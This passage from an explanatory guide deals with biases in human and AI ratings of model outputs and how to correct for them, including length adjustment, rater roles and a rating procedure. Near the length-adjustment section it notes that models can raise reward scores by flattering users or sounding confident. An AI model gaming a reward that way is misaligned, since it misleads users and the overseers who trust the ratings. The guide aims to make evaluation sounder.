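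*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) supports the broader concern about reward models. It compared pairs of answers that differed in one feature. Reward models chose vague answers and answers full of jargon much more often than people did, with a mismatch of more than 50%. The mismatch was only about 15% for structured answers, because the models and people favored structure to a similar degree. Better human ratings therefore aren't enough, because a reward model can add biases that the raters don't have.

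### When ratings of different qualities merge

Suppose the hospital asks people to score AI briefings separately for accuracy and clarity, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The better briefings may be both clearer and more accurate. The definitions may overlap, for instance if raters count a vague claim as both unclear and inaccurate. Or raters may be giving clear briefings credit for accuracy without checking (the halo effect).

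The hospital can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essay scores. When AI models scored essays on several traits, the average correlation between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the model, but most of this came from real differences between essays. Statistically correcting for those differences reduced the average to 0.26. The correction isn't reliable enough to settle the matter either, because it gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 for human raters in one version of the analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 for the same raters in another.

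It's better to change one quality at a time. The hospital could prepare three versions of each briefing and show each rater only one of them. These results are invented:

| Version | Average accuracy score (out of 7) | Average clarity score (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Same claims, clumsy wording | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Same wording, three wrong figures | 5.3 | 5.7 |

Clumsy wording lowered the accuracy score by 0.9 points, although every claim stayed the same. Three wrong figures lowered it by only 0.3. These raters' accuracy scores therefore depended more on the wording than on whether the facts were right.

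The test works only if the rewrite leaves the claims unchanged, as *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) illustrates. Readers preferred AI-polished versions of scientific texts for clarity and, more weakly, for authenticity, which the polishing instructions hadn't mentioned. The preference for authenticity could be a halo effect, but polishing may also have changed the text in ways that made it seem more authentic.

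Hosking and colleagues showed human raters some answers beside the wrong question, which makes an answer irrelevant but no less true. Raters still marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions asked them to judge each kind of error separately. Listing the errors separately on a rating form therefore doesn't guarantee that raters will judge them independently.

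AI models may be even worse than human raters at scoring separate qualities independently. In *DETECT* (2025), a paper on simplified German texts, models' scores for simplicity and for preserving meaning had a correlation above 0.8, compared with 0.25 for human raters. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o and found that its scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together.

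### Adjusting comparisons for length

Instead of asking raters to ignore length, an analyst can estimate its influence and subtract it. Suppose raters compare answers from two models, A and B:

logit P(A beats B) = θA − θB + β × (length difference)

P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A's answer, and logit P means ln[P ÷ (1 − P)]. Each θ is a model's estimated quality after adjusting for answer length. β is how strongly raters favour longer answers, which the analyst estimates from many comparisons.

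Say θA − θB is −0.2, so A is worse, while β is 0.5 and A's answer is one unit longer. A unit could be one standard deviation of length. The right-hand side is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.3) = 57%

The worse answer wins 57% of the time, but it would win 45% of the time if the answers were equally long. Ranking the models by θ instead of by wins puts B first.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that controlling for length substantially changes the order of models in rankings based on public votes. It also cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match about 57% of people's choices in two large collections.

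But the formula removes only the effects of cues the analyst includes. Suppose A also sounds more confident, and raters' preference for confidence adds 0.4 to its score. The estimate of θA − θB then becomes −0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2, and the worse model ranks first even after the length adjustment. Adding a measure of confidence would help, but raters may also respond to cues that nobody has measured.

The formula also penalizes useful detail as if it were padding. If A's briefing is longer because it warns that some patients share a phone, the adjustment removes credit for the warning. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work from 2025 in which two methods of reducing length bias in reward models more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

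Even if developers remove the reward for length during training, the model can still raise its score by flattering the user or sounding more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and a confident tone as the features that a correction for length is most likely to affect.

No adjustment can add information that the raters never had. If no rater noticed that the 38% fall in missed appointments had no source, the error won't lower θ.

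### Who should rate what

Raters also need to know what to look for, and different people notice different things. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users of such services and five pre-2025 AI models to write criteria for judging AI answers. Each wrote a first set after reading the request to the AI, then revised or added to it after seeing three answers.

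The experts wrote specific criteria based on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted any recommended cereal to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain language and layout. The AI models' criteria, such as giving "clear, actionable dietary advice", mostly restated the request.

After seeing the answers, people added criteria about what was missing or wrong, but the AI models didn't. One answer about weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful. She added a rule against them, but the AI model missed the problem.

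Seeing the answers also drew the experts' attention to presentation. The dietitians wrote no criteria about formatting or ease of understanding beforehand, but wrote an average of 1.4 and 4.2, respectively, afterwards. Those criteria may be sensible, but the change is a good reason to have experts write down their standards for accuracy before they see an answer.

The following division of work largely follows Szymanski and colleagues' recommendations:

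| Question | Who should answer it | When to write the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Are the claims true, and is anything important missing? | Subject experts | Before seeing any answers, with additions afterwards |
| Can the intended readers understand and use it? | Those readers | While reading the answers |
| Does it cover every part of the request? | An AI model, with a person checking a sample | Before seeing any answers |

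The study was small, and it didn't test whether these criteria lead to more accurate ratings. The AI models had only brief instructions, and better prompts or newer models might give better results.

### A rating procedure

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but the evidence supports most of its steps:

1. **Write the accuracy criteria first.** For the hospital's briefings, an accountant and someone from the appointments desk could list what a good answer must contain before they read one.
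2. **Give raters the sources.** If the task involves a long document, the reward model needs the document too. Otherwise, training can reward arguments that only sound right.
3. **Allow enough time.** At five minutes a claim, raters could judge 150 briefings of eight claims each in 100 hours. At the speed of Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, they could judge more than 4,000 outputs. Collecting more ratings averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share.
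4. **Rate accuracy claim by claim.** Raters see the claims as a plain list, without the original layout, and mark each one as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. They copy the passage that decided it. They then compare the whole briefing with the experts' list to find omissions.
5. **Ask different people about clarity.** Someone who has just admired the writing may be too generous about the facts.
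6. **Ask for an overall preference last.** In Hosking and colleagues' study, overall scores matched the errors more closely when raters had looked for errors first. Part of this may be because the same people gave both judgements, whereas the comparison used two separate groups.
7. **Keep the scores separate.** A briefing that scores 4 out of 10 for accuracy and 10 for clarity averages 7, which beats one that scores 8 and 5. The hospital should set a minimum for accuracy, then use clarity to choose among the briefings that pass.
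8. **Plant errors.** The organisers put the same known errors into polished and plain versions of some briefings, and give each rater only one version. If raters find 60% of the errors in the plain versions and 40% in the polished ones, their ratings still favour polish, and the organisers should fix the process before using the ratings. They should also remove the briefings with planted errors from any training data.
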